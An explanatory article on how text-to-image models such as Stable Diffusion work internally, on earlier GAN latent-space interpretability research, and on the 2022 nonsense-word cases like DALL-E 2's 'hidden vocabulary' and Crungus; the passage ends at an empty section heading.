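# Unexplained Behaviour in Text-to-Image Models and the Difficulty of Probing Their Latent Spaces

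## How a text-to-image model turns words and noise into a picture

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Such programs reached a wide public in 2022. By November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Engineers build the models by training neural networks on large collections of captioned pictures, and nobody specifies what a given word should look like. Since 2022 users have reported results they didn't ask for and couldn't explain. A made-up word seemed to produce the same sort of creature repeatedly. A request for the "opposite" of an actor led, after a few turns, to a woman's face that kept reappearing. More recently, requests to restore a photograph that nobody had attached produced disturbing scenes.

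People who try to explain such pictures usually appeal to the model's "latent space", the set of all number lists a model can use internally to represent an image, a text or a stage of its work. A model has several of these spaces, though the phrase suggests only one. They differ in size and content, so a claim that some creature "lives in the latent space" means little unless it specifies which one. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one prompt through a model whose parts are open to inspection.

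Stable Diffusion 1 is the usual choice. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, released its first versions in August 2022, and anyone can download and run them. *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook by Jonathan Whitaker, uses code to examine the parts of version 1-4. Ken Arnold later adapted it for a course at Calvin University. One of the notebook's prompts is "A picture of a puppy".

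### From words to numbers

The first component, the tokenizer, cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 49,408. Engineers make such a list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list as a new unit, and repeats until the list is full. Frequent words get their own token ("puppy" is number 6829), while the tokenizer breaks rare words into shorter pieces from the list. It does the same to a nonword, a made-up string that is not a word in any language. The tokenizer cannot reject a nonword, so its pieces go on to the next stage just as "puppy" does.

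The tokenizer turns every prompt into a sequence of exactly 77 positions and cuts off anything too long to fit. The five words of this prompt, plus a start marker and an end marker, take up seven positions, and padding fills the other 70.

Next, the text encoder looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token, its embedding, and adds another 768 that depend only on the token's position. The sums then pass through a transformer, a network whose layers let positions exchange information. The output has 77 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each position, or 59,136 numbers in all. In this encoder, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Whitaker checked this by replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of token 2368, "cat". The output rows before the swapped word stayed the same, and every row from that point on changed, including the padding.

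This encoder is the text half of CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pictures and their captions, giving more than a billion possible pairs, of which only 32,768 were correct. Training pushed the embeddings of each picture and its own caption toward the same direction and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP thus learned to match captions to pictures, but not to generate pictures.

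CLIP's training compared only one of the text rows, the one at the end marker, with images. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives all of the rows, which CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* calls the encoder's "non-pooled" output. Most of the numbers that guide the picture therefore come from rows that were never compared directly with an image. CompVis also left CLIP fixed, so the rest of the system had to learn to use those rows as they were.

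### Starting noise and the compressed image

The picture begins as random numbers determined by a seed, which is a whole number such as 32. Computers produce these "random" numbers by a deterministic recipe, so the same seed always gives the same starting noise. It also gives the same picture if the prompt and other settings are unchanged. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* explains this to users who want repeatable output.

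The noise is a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 16,384 in total, while the finished image of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours holds 786,432. Stable Diffusion does nearly all its work on this smaller block and converts it to pixels only at the end. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this arrangement in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. Training the strongest image models of the time directly on pixels took hundreds of days of processor time, and most of the information in a digital image is detail that the eye barely registers. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other restores it. In Stable Diffusion, each patch of 8 × 8 pixels, or 192 values, is compressed to four numbers. When Whitaker compressed and restored a photograph of a macaw, small differences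 appeared around the eye.

Rombach's group tested compression that shrank each side of the image by factors from 1 to 32. Training was very slow with little or no shrinking, and at 32 too much information was lost for the results to keep improving. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well, and Stable Diffusion uses 8.

### Removing the noise

The denoiser turns the block of noise into a compressed picture. To train it, CompVis took compressed images, mixed in known amounts of random noise, and adjusted the network until it could predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. Write x for the noisy block and e(x, prompt) for the network's prediction. Training reduces the average of

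(actual noise − e(x, prompt))²

over many images and many noise levels. (The network also receives the noise level as an input, which the notation leaves out.)

Generation reverses this process. The block starts as pure noise, the network predicts what part of it is noise, and a procedure called the sampler removes a little of that. The network then makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner block. Whitaker's run used 30 such steps. The prediction is poor at high noise levels, and subtracting all the predicted noise at once gives a blurry mess, so the sampler takes small steps that let later predictions correct earlier ones. Whitaker displayed both the working block and the network's running estimate of the final image, and found that the estimate seemed to change drastically in the early steps while the block changed gradually.

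The starting block affects the final picture. In another run, Whitaker started from the macaw photograph, compressed and partly obscured by noise, and asked for "A colorful dancer, nat geo photo". The new picture kept some of the parrot's colours and structure. Pure noise also has accidental patterns, which can affect the picture in the same way.

The words enter through cross-attention, which sits in many layers of the denoiser. At each such layer the network converts every position in its working image into a list of numbers, the query, and every one of the 77 text rows into two more lists, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. After a fixed rescaling, a function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

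share of token i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j

The position then receives the tokens' values, mixed in those proportions. For example, if the scores for a patch near the middle of the picture are 2 for "puppy", 1 for "picture" and 0 for "of", and we ignore the other rows, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The patch then takes 67% of its mixture from "puppy", 24% from "picture" and 9% from "of". The real calculation has 77 shares for every position. Each layer has its own learned matrices for producing queries, keys and values, so how much a patch depends on the word "puppy" is calculated separately at each layer, and again at each step.

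### Guidance

Left to itself, this process often follows the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a remedy that almost every later system adopted in some form. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler uses

guided prediction = e(x, no prompt) + w[e(x, prompt) − e(x, no prompt)]

where w is the guidance weight. Take a single number out of the 16,384. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. The prompt has made a difference of 0.10. With w = 0 the result is 0.20 and the prompt has no effect; with w = 1 it is 0.30, the network's plain prediction. Whitaker's setting was 7.5, which gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. That is more than three times what the network predicted under either condition. Where the two predictions agree, guidance changes nothing.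 (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their w is smaller by one, and readers who compare settings across papers should watch for this. Negative weights, which push away from the prompt, come up later with the face known as Loab.)

Stable Diffusion encodes an empty text for the prediction without a prompt. CompVis prepared versions 1-3 and 1-4 for this by deleting the caption from 10% of the training examples.

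The gain from guidance can be large. Rombach and colleagues tested an earlier text-to-image model on a standard set of captions using FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures lie from those of real photographs. A guidance weight of just 1.5 lowered the score from 23.31 to 12.63, where lower is better. Guidance also makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with a toy distribution of three overlapping clusters, in which each cluster shrinks and moves away from its neighbours as guidance grows. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off, with weights above 1 moving the result away from what the model would produce unprompted and reducing the diversity of the samples.

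Why guidance works so well is not fully understood. If both predictions were exact, their difference would point toward images that an ideal classifier would match more confidently to the prompt. But a trained network's predictions are not exact, and Ho and Salimans note that their difference is in general not the gradient of any classifier. They add that it was not obvious in advance that a classifier obtained by inverting a generative model would give useful guidance. The guidance weights people use also produce an exaggerated prediction, while the training objective rewards the plain one. Guidance is therefore a plausible cause when a picture looks like a caricature of its prompt.

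After the last step the decoder half of the autoencoder converts the 16,384 numbers into pixels, and the puppy appears.

### Several latent spaces

The steps above involve at least three latent spaces, which the table lists alongside the pixels. The last row comes from a different model, the largest in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022). The table uses it because its layers are all the same size and easy to count. It makes smaller pictures, of 256 × 256 pixels.

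| Space | Shape | Count of numbers | What determines a point in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 77 × 768 | 59,136 | The prompt |
| Compressed image | 4 × 64 × 64 | 16,384 | Prompt, seed, settings and step |
| Pixels, for comparison | 3 × 512 × 512 | 786,432 | The final compressed image |
| Denoiser activations, one layer at one step | 256 × 1,152 | 294,912 | All of the above inputs, plus the layer |

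The activations are the intermediate results inside the denoiser. The model in the last row has 28 layers. Counting only what each layer passes to the next, it produces about 8.3 million activations per step, or about 2 billion over the 250 steps that Peebles and Xie used for evaluation, to make one small picture. A researcher who wants to know where a model represents "puppy" has to decide which of these to examine.

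A location in one space does not translate simply into a location in another, except between compressed images and pixels, because the two halves of the autoencoder were trained together to convert each into the other, with some loss. Text and images have no equivalent pair of converters. The embedding of "A picture of a puppy" goes with as many pictures as there are seeds. Many different prompts could also have led to much the same puppy, and most points in the text space correspond to no prompt. Whitaker made one of these points by averaging the token embeddings of "puppy" and "skunk". No typed word produces that list of numbers, yet the model generated a cross between the two animals from it.

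The activations are even harder to interpret, because they exist only while the network is running and depend on the prompt, the noise and the step together. A pattern that goes with fur in one layer late in the process may mean nothing in another layer, or in the same layer ten steps earlier. Two pictures described as "close together in latent space" could therefore have similar text representations, similar compressed images or similar activations in some layer of the denoiser, and none of these guarantees the others.

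### Newer designs

Stable Diffusion 1's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its working image in stages and then enlarges it again. It mostly uses convolutions, which combine each point with its immediate neighbours. Peebles and Xie showed that this structure is not essential. Their diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The design does not favour neighbouring patches, so, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, the network has to learn all spatial structure from data. According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training with limited data, the main models used U-Nets until about 2023, and then transformers took over. Many of the newer networks also drop cross-attention, which passes information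 only from the text to the image. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes a variant called MMDiT, in which text and image tokens have separate parameters but attend to each other jointly. The text rows, which stay the same from the first step to the last in Stable Diffusion 1, change from layer to layer along with the picture under joint attention, which makes it hard to separate the text space from the image space.

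Newer models also rely less on CLIP. *SeFi-Image* (2026) presents a model that uses a language model, Qwen3-VL, as its text encoder, and notes that another recent system, FLUX.2, makes a similar choice. It justifies this choice by pointing to what early models did badly, such as counting, spatial relations and rare concepts. The model's denoiser processes text and image separately at first and then as one sequence. In *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026), a model that works token by token plans the layout and passes its internal states to a diffusion transformer of about 4 billion parameters, which renders the picture. Some networks skip the compressed image and work on pixels directly, as *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) discusses.

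Some systems generate images within a language model. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), whereas a diffusion model turns noise into data. Engineers can combine the two methods or extend the first to pictures. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (2026) belongs to this line of work and cites as predecessors Chameleon, which handles text and images together from the first layer, and LMFusion, which adapts an existing language model to produce both. If a model draws its image tokens one after another, each draw is random, and there may be no single block of starting noise for a seed to fix.

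Outsiders know much less about how the most widely used systems work. OpenAI's current model is available through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and a programming interface. The announcement covers visual quality, animation, developer controls and pricing, but has no section on architecture. A chat assistant may also rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. Someone who gets a strange picture from such a service cannot inspect the tokens, the noise and the intermediate steps as Whitaker did. Much of the detailed evidence about odd behaviour therefore comes from open models, many of them older.

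### What "unexplained" can mean

A picture can be unexplained in more than one sense, even when every part of the model can be inspected. Sometimes the cause is unknown. For example, a user types a nonword and gets birds, and nobody has yet established whether the tokenizer, CLIP, the training pictures or chance is responsible.

In other cases, such as guidance, the cause is known only in outline. The formula fits on one line, and anyone can confirm that raising w makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and resemble one another more. But the theory does not fully explain why exaggerating the difference between two imperfect predictions gives such good pictures, or predict how it will affect a particular unusual prompt.

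Sometimes the cause of an image is completely known, but the image still can't be predicted. The seed, the prompt and the model's published parameters together determine what Stable Diffusion generates, and a second run with the same three will produce the same image. Yet nobody can work out from the seed 32 which way the puppy will face. The only practical way to find out is to run all 30 steps and look at the result.

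## Latent spaces that seemed smooth and readable, before 2022

Before diffusion models became dominant, much of the research on how image generators work internally studied generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which date from 2014. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The GANs in this section use no written prompt. The list, commonly of 512 numbers, determines nearly everything in the picture, so anyone who wanted to know what such a model could draw had one fairly small space to search. Several results suggested that this space was also well organised.

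### Arithmetic with faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs that made small pictures from lists of 100 numbers. For a model of bedrooms, they picked random points in the latent space and generated pictures from the points in between. Every picture along the way looked plausibly like a bedroom, and in one sequence a room without a window gradually gained a giant one. A generator that had only memorised its training photographs should have jumped from one photograph to another.

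They then tried arithmetic. Researchers working on language had found that the embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", lies closest to that of "queen". The same recipe for faces would be

smiling man ≈ smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

where each term is a list of 100 numbers and the generator turns the result into a picture. When Radford and colleagues used a single face for each term, the results were unstable. When they averaged the lists of three faces per term, the results became consistent. The likely reason is that the list for one face also determines its pose, hair and lighting, and averaging cancels some of that out. The same sums on raw pixels gave only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

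They also averaged four samples to get a "turn" direction that runs from faces looking left to faces looking right. Adding it to random faces turned their heads. These results show that the latent space had some linear structure, but not how far it extended, since people chose the example faces by eye and the paper gives no failure rate.

### Finding directions with labels

Two methods published in 2020 used very large samples instead of a handful of chosen faces. Both worked on StyleGAN, among other models. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, which converts a list of random numbers, called Z, into a second list, called W, and builds the picture from W. The paper measured smoothness by dividing a path between two points into short segments and adding up how much the picture changed over each. By this measure, paths through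 W were substantially shorter than paths through Z, which means they passed through fewer unrelated pictures.

The method that used labels came from Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*. They generated 500,000 faces and had a separate classifier score each for age, gender, smile, glasses and pose. For every attribute they kept the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores, because the classifier was unreliable on borderline cases such as middle-aged faces. They then fitted a flat boundary through the latent space that separated the two groups. The direction n at right angles to that boundary is the direction for the attribute, and

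new list = old list + α·n

makes a face older, say, when α is positive and younger when it is negative.

In an earlier GAN called PGGAN, these boundaries sorted more than 95% of held-out clear cases correctly, and more than 75% of all the remaining faces. The lower figure is a better estimate of accuracy on a randomly drawn face, though the classifier probably caused some of the errors.

The directions were not independent of one another. Making a face older also tended to make it male, and adding glasses raised its age score considerably. Shen and colleagues traced this to the training photographs, in which age, gender and glasses correlate in much the same way. Their remedy was to subtract from one direction the part that it shares with another:

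corrected n₁ = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Suppose that in a two-dimensional latent space the age direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the gender direction is (0, 1). Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives an overlap of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (0, 1) from the age direction leaves (0.8, 0), a direction that changes age without moving toward or away from the gender boundary.

The edits worked well for small steps near a boundary, but after a large enough step the face no longer looked like the same person. Random lists of 512 numbers almost never fall more than 5 units from a given boundary, so a long step leads to points that the generator rarely received as input in training.

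### Finding directions without labels

A classifier can only find attributes that somebody chose in advance. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used no classifier in *GANSpace*. They drew a million random lists, converted them to W, and applied principal component analysis. This standard technique finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on through all 512. The computation took about two minutes on a desktop computer. A person then moved a slider along each direction, watched what changed, and named the direction.

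Changes of layout and viewpoint appeared only in the first 20 or so directions. The first 100 were enough to determine the overall look of a picture, and the other 412 made subtle adjustments. To test this ordering, Härkönen and colleagues held the first eight directions fixed for a picture of a cat and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. Holding eight random directions fixed did not have this effect.

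The names people gave the sliders did not fully describe what the directions did. The second direction for faces mixed head rotation with gender, although applying it only to the first three layers of the generator gave a purer rotation. Making a car "sportier" also put it on an open road, presumably because advertisers photograph sports cars that way. Some combinations never appeared. For example, the "wrinkles" direction aged adults but did almost nothing to a child. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes GANSpace's directions as sometimes recognisable but often entangled, and uses a newer tool for diffusion models instead.

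### Switching units off and on

Directions describe the input to a generator. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked at the layers inside it. A layer of the GANs they studied contains 512 units, each of which produces a small map of activations, high in some parts of the picture and low in others. They enlarged each map to the size of the picture, marked the area where it exceeded a threshold, and compared that area with the objects that a separate recognition model had outlined. The score was

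overlap score = area in both / area in either

averaged over many pictures. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a table covers 100, and 50 of these coincide, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. One unit in a model of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables of many colours, shapes and viewpoints. The bar for labelling a unit was much lower, at 0.05.

A unit's label also depended on how many pictures people looked at. People who saw the 20 pictures that activated one unit most strongly called it a "sofa" unit, but over a sample of 1,000 pictures, its activations mostly fell on ceilings.

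Even a good match between a unit and an object is only a correlation. A unit that is active wherever there is shade under a tree would match trees quite well, yet switching it off might brighten the grass and leave the trees unchanged. To find out which units produce the trees, researchers have to change the units and look at the result.

Bau and colleagues did this in both directions. They switched a set of units off by setting their activations to zero, and on by setting them to the average value that they take where the object is present. The causal effect of the set on trees is then

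effect = amount of tree with the units on − amount of tree with the units off

averaged over many pictures and positions. Objects tended to depend on several units together, so the researchers searched for the set with the largest effect instead of testing units one by one. In a model of churches, switching off more and more of the tree units removed more and more of the trees, while the buildings remained. Radford and colleagues had tried a cruder version in 2015: they switched off 200 maps associated with windows, and most windows disappeared, some of them turning into doors or mirrors.

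Some objects were hard to remove. In a model of conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units erased most people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs got smaller but seldom vanished, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture of that kind of room contains it. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

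Switching on door units could produce a door, but only in certain places. On a church wall, the door's size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. The change still reached later layers in those places, but more weakly, and the researchers could not explain how the later layers suppressed it.

The most practical result was a way to reduce flaws in generated pictures. A person spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that were active in distorted parts of pictures. Switching them off lowered the FID of the affected pictures from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units gave 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

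### What unlabelled pictures cannot settle

Many researchers hoped to go beyond useful sliders and have a network discover, from pictures alone, a representation in which each number corresponds to one real property of the scene, such as size, colour or position. They call such a representation disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning one from pictures alone is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data.

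A two-number example gives the idea. Suppose that every picture shows a disc, that a determines its size and b its colour, and that a and b are independent draws from the same bell curve. Plotted as points, many such pairs form a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The rotated cloud is just as round, and u and v are again independent draws from the same bell curve. A second generator could take u and v, rotate them back, and draw the same discs with the same frequencies. But raising u by 1 raises both a and b by about 0.71, so it changes size and colour together. Nobody could tell from the discs alone, however many there were, whether a and b or u and v are the "true" factors, because both generators produce the same discs equally often.

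The theorem extends this beyond bell curves and rotations. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new number depends on all the old ones while the overall distribution stays the same. The search could still succeed in practice if real pictures have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit, and Locatello and colleagues ask only that researchers state the assumption openly. InterFaceGAN avoids the problem by adding labels. GANSpace assumes that the directions of greatest spread are the meaningful ones, which can help only in a space like W, where the cloud of points is not round. GANSpace points out that no direction in Z is special.

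To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six strengths of the constraint each method imposes, seven data sets and 50 training seeds. The seeds here fix the random numbers used in training, not the noise behind a picture. The data sets were simple, with known factors, and they used six scores to measure how well each model had separated those factors.

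The choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and strength together accounted for 59%, and the training seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A poor setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one, and the researchers found no way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. When they took the best setting from one data set and tried it on another, using the same score, it matched or beat a random choice in only 59.3% of trials. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled sometimes differs from one score to another.

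These models were autoencoders, not GANs, and the pictures were toy-like, so the percentages may not apply to StyleGAN. The dependence on the training seed is a more general concern, and it also affects the feature lists that sparse autoencoders produce.

### Why diffusion models were harder to explore

The noise from which a diffusion model starts is the obvious counterpart to a GAN's input list. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, tested this noise with a model of faces. They ran the denoising process backward from two photographs to find the noise that would regenerate each, then generated pictures from mixtures of the two noise samples. The results kept the general composition and background colours but resembled neither person. In the same test, StyleGAN moved smoothly between two faces, although its versions of the original photographs were poor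 likenesses.

In *Smooth Diffusion*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) later measured how unevenly Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures changed as the noise changed. For each of 500 prompts, they generated pictures from two blocks of noise and nine evenly spaced mixtures of them, then calculated how much the steps from one picture to the next varied in size. A score of zero would mean perfectly even changes. The model scored 38.63. Extra training that rewarded smoothness lowered the score to 16.54 with no loss of picture quality. Rewarding smoothness ten times as strongly lowered it to 11.51 but made the pictures clearly worse. The unevenness was therefore partly a product of training.

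Researchers can also examine the denoiser's activations, but there are far more of them. In *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, Schaerf (2024) compares the 512 numbers of a typical GAN with the 81,920 (1,280 × 8 × 8) that the narrowest part of a diffusion model's U-Net holds at every step. These numbers are still arranged by position in the picture. Schaerf also reports that similar colours have similar representations in StyleGAN but not in the diffusion models tested, though he calls this research very preliminary.

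*DiffSDA* (2025) notes that diffusion models are not inherently designed to learn meaningful representations. GANs were not either, since their training rewarded only convincing pictures, but a GAN had to encode almost every difference between two pictures in one short list of numbers. Diffusion models have no such bottleneck. Preechakul and colleagues added one by training an extra network that summarises a picture in 512 numbers and passes them to the denoiser. When those numbers were fixed, new noise changed only details such as hair and skin, and moving gradually from one picture's numbers to another's changed the face smoothly. Stable Diffusion has no such list, although researchers later found usable directions inside the denoisers of diffusion models.

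## Nonsense words that produce consistent pictures, summer 2022

By 2022, a researcher with the right files could use sliders to adjust a GAN's internals or switch off its units. Most people who used the new text-to-image models could only type a prompt and look at the picture, and some of them began typing made-up words.

At the end of May, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 seemed to have developed its own vocabulary. Certain strings that looked random to people appeared to work as words for "birds" or "vegetables" in prompts. They had found these strings in pictures the model generated.

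### The farmers' subtitles

When a prompt called for written words, DALL-E 2 usually put gibberish in the picture. To find a gibberish string that would produce pictures of vegetables, Daras and Dimakis would ask for a book with the word "vegetables" written on it, or for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". They then transcribed the lettering that appeared, submitted parts of it as new prompts, and looked at the results.

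The farmers' picture contained the strings "Vicootes", which produced pictures of vegetables when used as a prompt, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables. When they repeated the experiment, they got "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs and other pests. They then combined the strings as "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", and some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. The bird string also worked in several styles, such as a cartoon, although it sometimes produced flying insects instead. In another example, a picture of two whales "talking about food" had a subtitle that produced seafood when the researchers used it as a prompt.

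Transcribing the text in the images requires judgment. The paper gives the whales' subtitle as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", or something close to it, while Daras and Dimakis's project page has "Wa ch zod rea." and spells the bird string in two ways. Different spellings can break into different tokens, so whoever transcribes the wobbly letters partly determines the model's input.

Daras and Dimakis were open about the weaknesses of their case. They had only query access, so they could send prompts and receive pictures but could not inspect the embeddings. The "Contarra" string gave bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Some gibberish led to unrelated pictures, and finding a robust string took a lot of experimentation. They did not report how many strings they tried. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI,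 noted that the paper had only a handful of quantitative results and did not specify the number of attempts with the bird string. Without those counts, nobody can work out how many good strings to expect by chance.

Daras and Dimakis proposed a more modest explanation than their title suggests. They conjectured that the strings were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, which are inputs that look meaningless to a person but have an embedding close to that of an ordinary word such as "bird".

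### Repeat tests and replies

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, soon ran his own tests and posted the results on Twitter. Adding "3D render" to the bug prompt gave him sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reported that adding "cartoons" gave him grandmothers. He also asked for two whales talking about food, and kept going until he got a picture with legible text. *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* (Felton, 2022) reports that the text was "Evve waeles", which Hilton took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales".

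The style test is damaging because an English word keeps its meaning when a style is added, so "A bug, 3D render" still gives a bug. The whale test undermines the idea that gibberish in a picture encodes what the picture is about. If the model was misspelling words from the prompt, a misspelling might share enough letters with the original to lead back to the topic, and "Vicootes" does look a little like "vegetables". Misspelling would not explain how a prompt about vegetables led to birds. But the story about birds in the vegetable patch came after the result, and insects, tractors or rain would have fit equally well.

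Hilton's best guess was that the results were due to chance, or perhaps that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the two-part Latin name of a species. He conceded that this string produced birds every time. Daras replied that the vocabulary was robust in easy prompts but not in hard ones, that "vicootes" means vegetables in some contexts and not in others, and that an adversarial attack need not work every time to matter. The last point is fair, but it doesn't show that the strings are words, because an input can cause errors occasionally without meaning anything.

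Joscha Bach (2022), a cognitive scientist, accepted that a nonsense prompt could produce pictures of birds but rejected the link to the text in the model's pictures. He argued that DALL-E 2 pieced letters together from fragments too coarsely to spell consistently. Its strings somewhat resembled what the prompt asked for, but they were different every time, whereas a model with a word for vegetables should write that word more than once.

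Bach also explained why a random string can produce consistent pictures. Every string, even a nonword, gets an embedding, and the same string always gets the same one. If that embedding happens to lie in a region the model associates with birds, the model will keep producing birds whatever the starting noise. Consistent pictures alone are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to link that particular string with what the pictures show.

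This does not predict which strings will work or what they will produce. An article in The Conversation noted that removing individual characters from the gibberish seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways, which suggests that the exact spelling mattered. The article also warned that few people could use DALL-E 2 at the time, and that those who could were sharing hand-picked pictures.

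### Crungus

The next nonsense word to become famous was "Crungus". In June 2022 Guy Kelly, a comedian and voice actor, typed it into DALL-E mini, a free public image generator later renamed Craiyon. The model produced a hairy, monstrous humanoid, and produced much the same creature when he tried again. According to TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon*, Kelly was confused because a Google search for the word showed nothing similar.

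In an interview relayed by Analytics Insight's *AI is Creating Digital Cryptids Back to Back!*, Kelly said he was looking for "plausible-sounding gibberish" that might give consistent results, and thought "Crungus" sounded a bit "goblinny". The word may not have been entirely new. According to a blog post by the data company Aya Data, New Scientist found an Urban Dictionary entry that refers to Crungus as a monster. The entry does not show that any training picture had the word in its caption. But Kelly and the entry's writer both connected the word with monsters, so its spelling may suggest one to English speakers in general, and a model trained on English captions could have learned the same association.

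Users also suggested that the source was Krampus, the horned figure of Alpine folklore. The prompt "Krampus" produced different pictures, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply treated one name as the other.

People often repeat that Crungus vanished when Craiyon's second version arrived in 2023. This is plausible, but the claim circulates without a source or a side-by-side test. The model did change. Weights & Biases' *Craiyon's New Model Has Released, Generates Sharper And Higher Quality Images* describes an August update that repaired the image encoder and decoder and added more training. In a forum thread titled *The Old Craiyon AI is DEAD*, a user mourns the original model but adds that it still ran in Google Colab, a service for running code online, so anyone could have given both models the word and compared the pictures. If Crungus did disappear, that would be unsurprising,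 because a retrained network can associate the same letters with something else.

### Pieces of words and the look of words

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested that the birds may be partly due to how CLIP's tokenizer splits "Apoploe". The pieces include "apo" and "plo", which also begin the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). Captions on bird photographs often include Latin names, so the encoder could have learned to associate those pieces with birds. Millière did not test this explanation, for example by building other strings from the same two pieces.

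Millière tested the general idea by building nonwords from parts of words for the same thing. The words for "birds" are *uccelli* in Italian, *oiseaux* in French, *Vögel* in German and *pájaros* in Spanish. He combined parts of all four into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 produced pictures of birds. "Farpapmaripterling", built from four words for butterfly, produced butterflies. He also published unselected samples for a further set of these hybrids, and they were highly consistent. This method worked far more reliably than copying gibberish out of pictures, because most of that gibberish had no stable association.

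The word pieces do not have to match the tokenizer's divisions. Millière cut the bird words at arbitrary points to make "voiscellpajaraux", and DALL-E 2 still drew birds. Given the same string, DALL-E mini, which has a different tokenizer and training data and is not a diffusion model, drew houses. Because the houses looked French, Millière suggests that the string's resemblance to French may have influenced DALL-E mini more than the pieces of bird words did.

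Millière's other group of nonwords need not contain any meaningful part of an existing word, as long as they resemble a familiar kind of word. Invented Latin species names produced images of organisms. "Vacyloraxin" looks like the name of a drug, and Millière used it to evoke medicines. "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes resembling a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. By combining Latin-looking forms with parts of English words, he could choose the kind of animal. "Scariosus ferocianensis" produced scorpions and other crawling things, while "cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals.

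"Apoploe vesrreaitais" has both features, since it shares pieces with bird names and looks like a species name. "Crungus" also has an ending common in Latin names. Millière's samples make it likely that such features contribute, but he did not count successes and failures against a control group. His results also weaken the comparison with a language, because made-up words could be part of a scene but English supplied the grammar. In the sentence about birds eating bugs, for example, "eating" connects the two strings.

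### Between two embeddings

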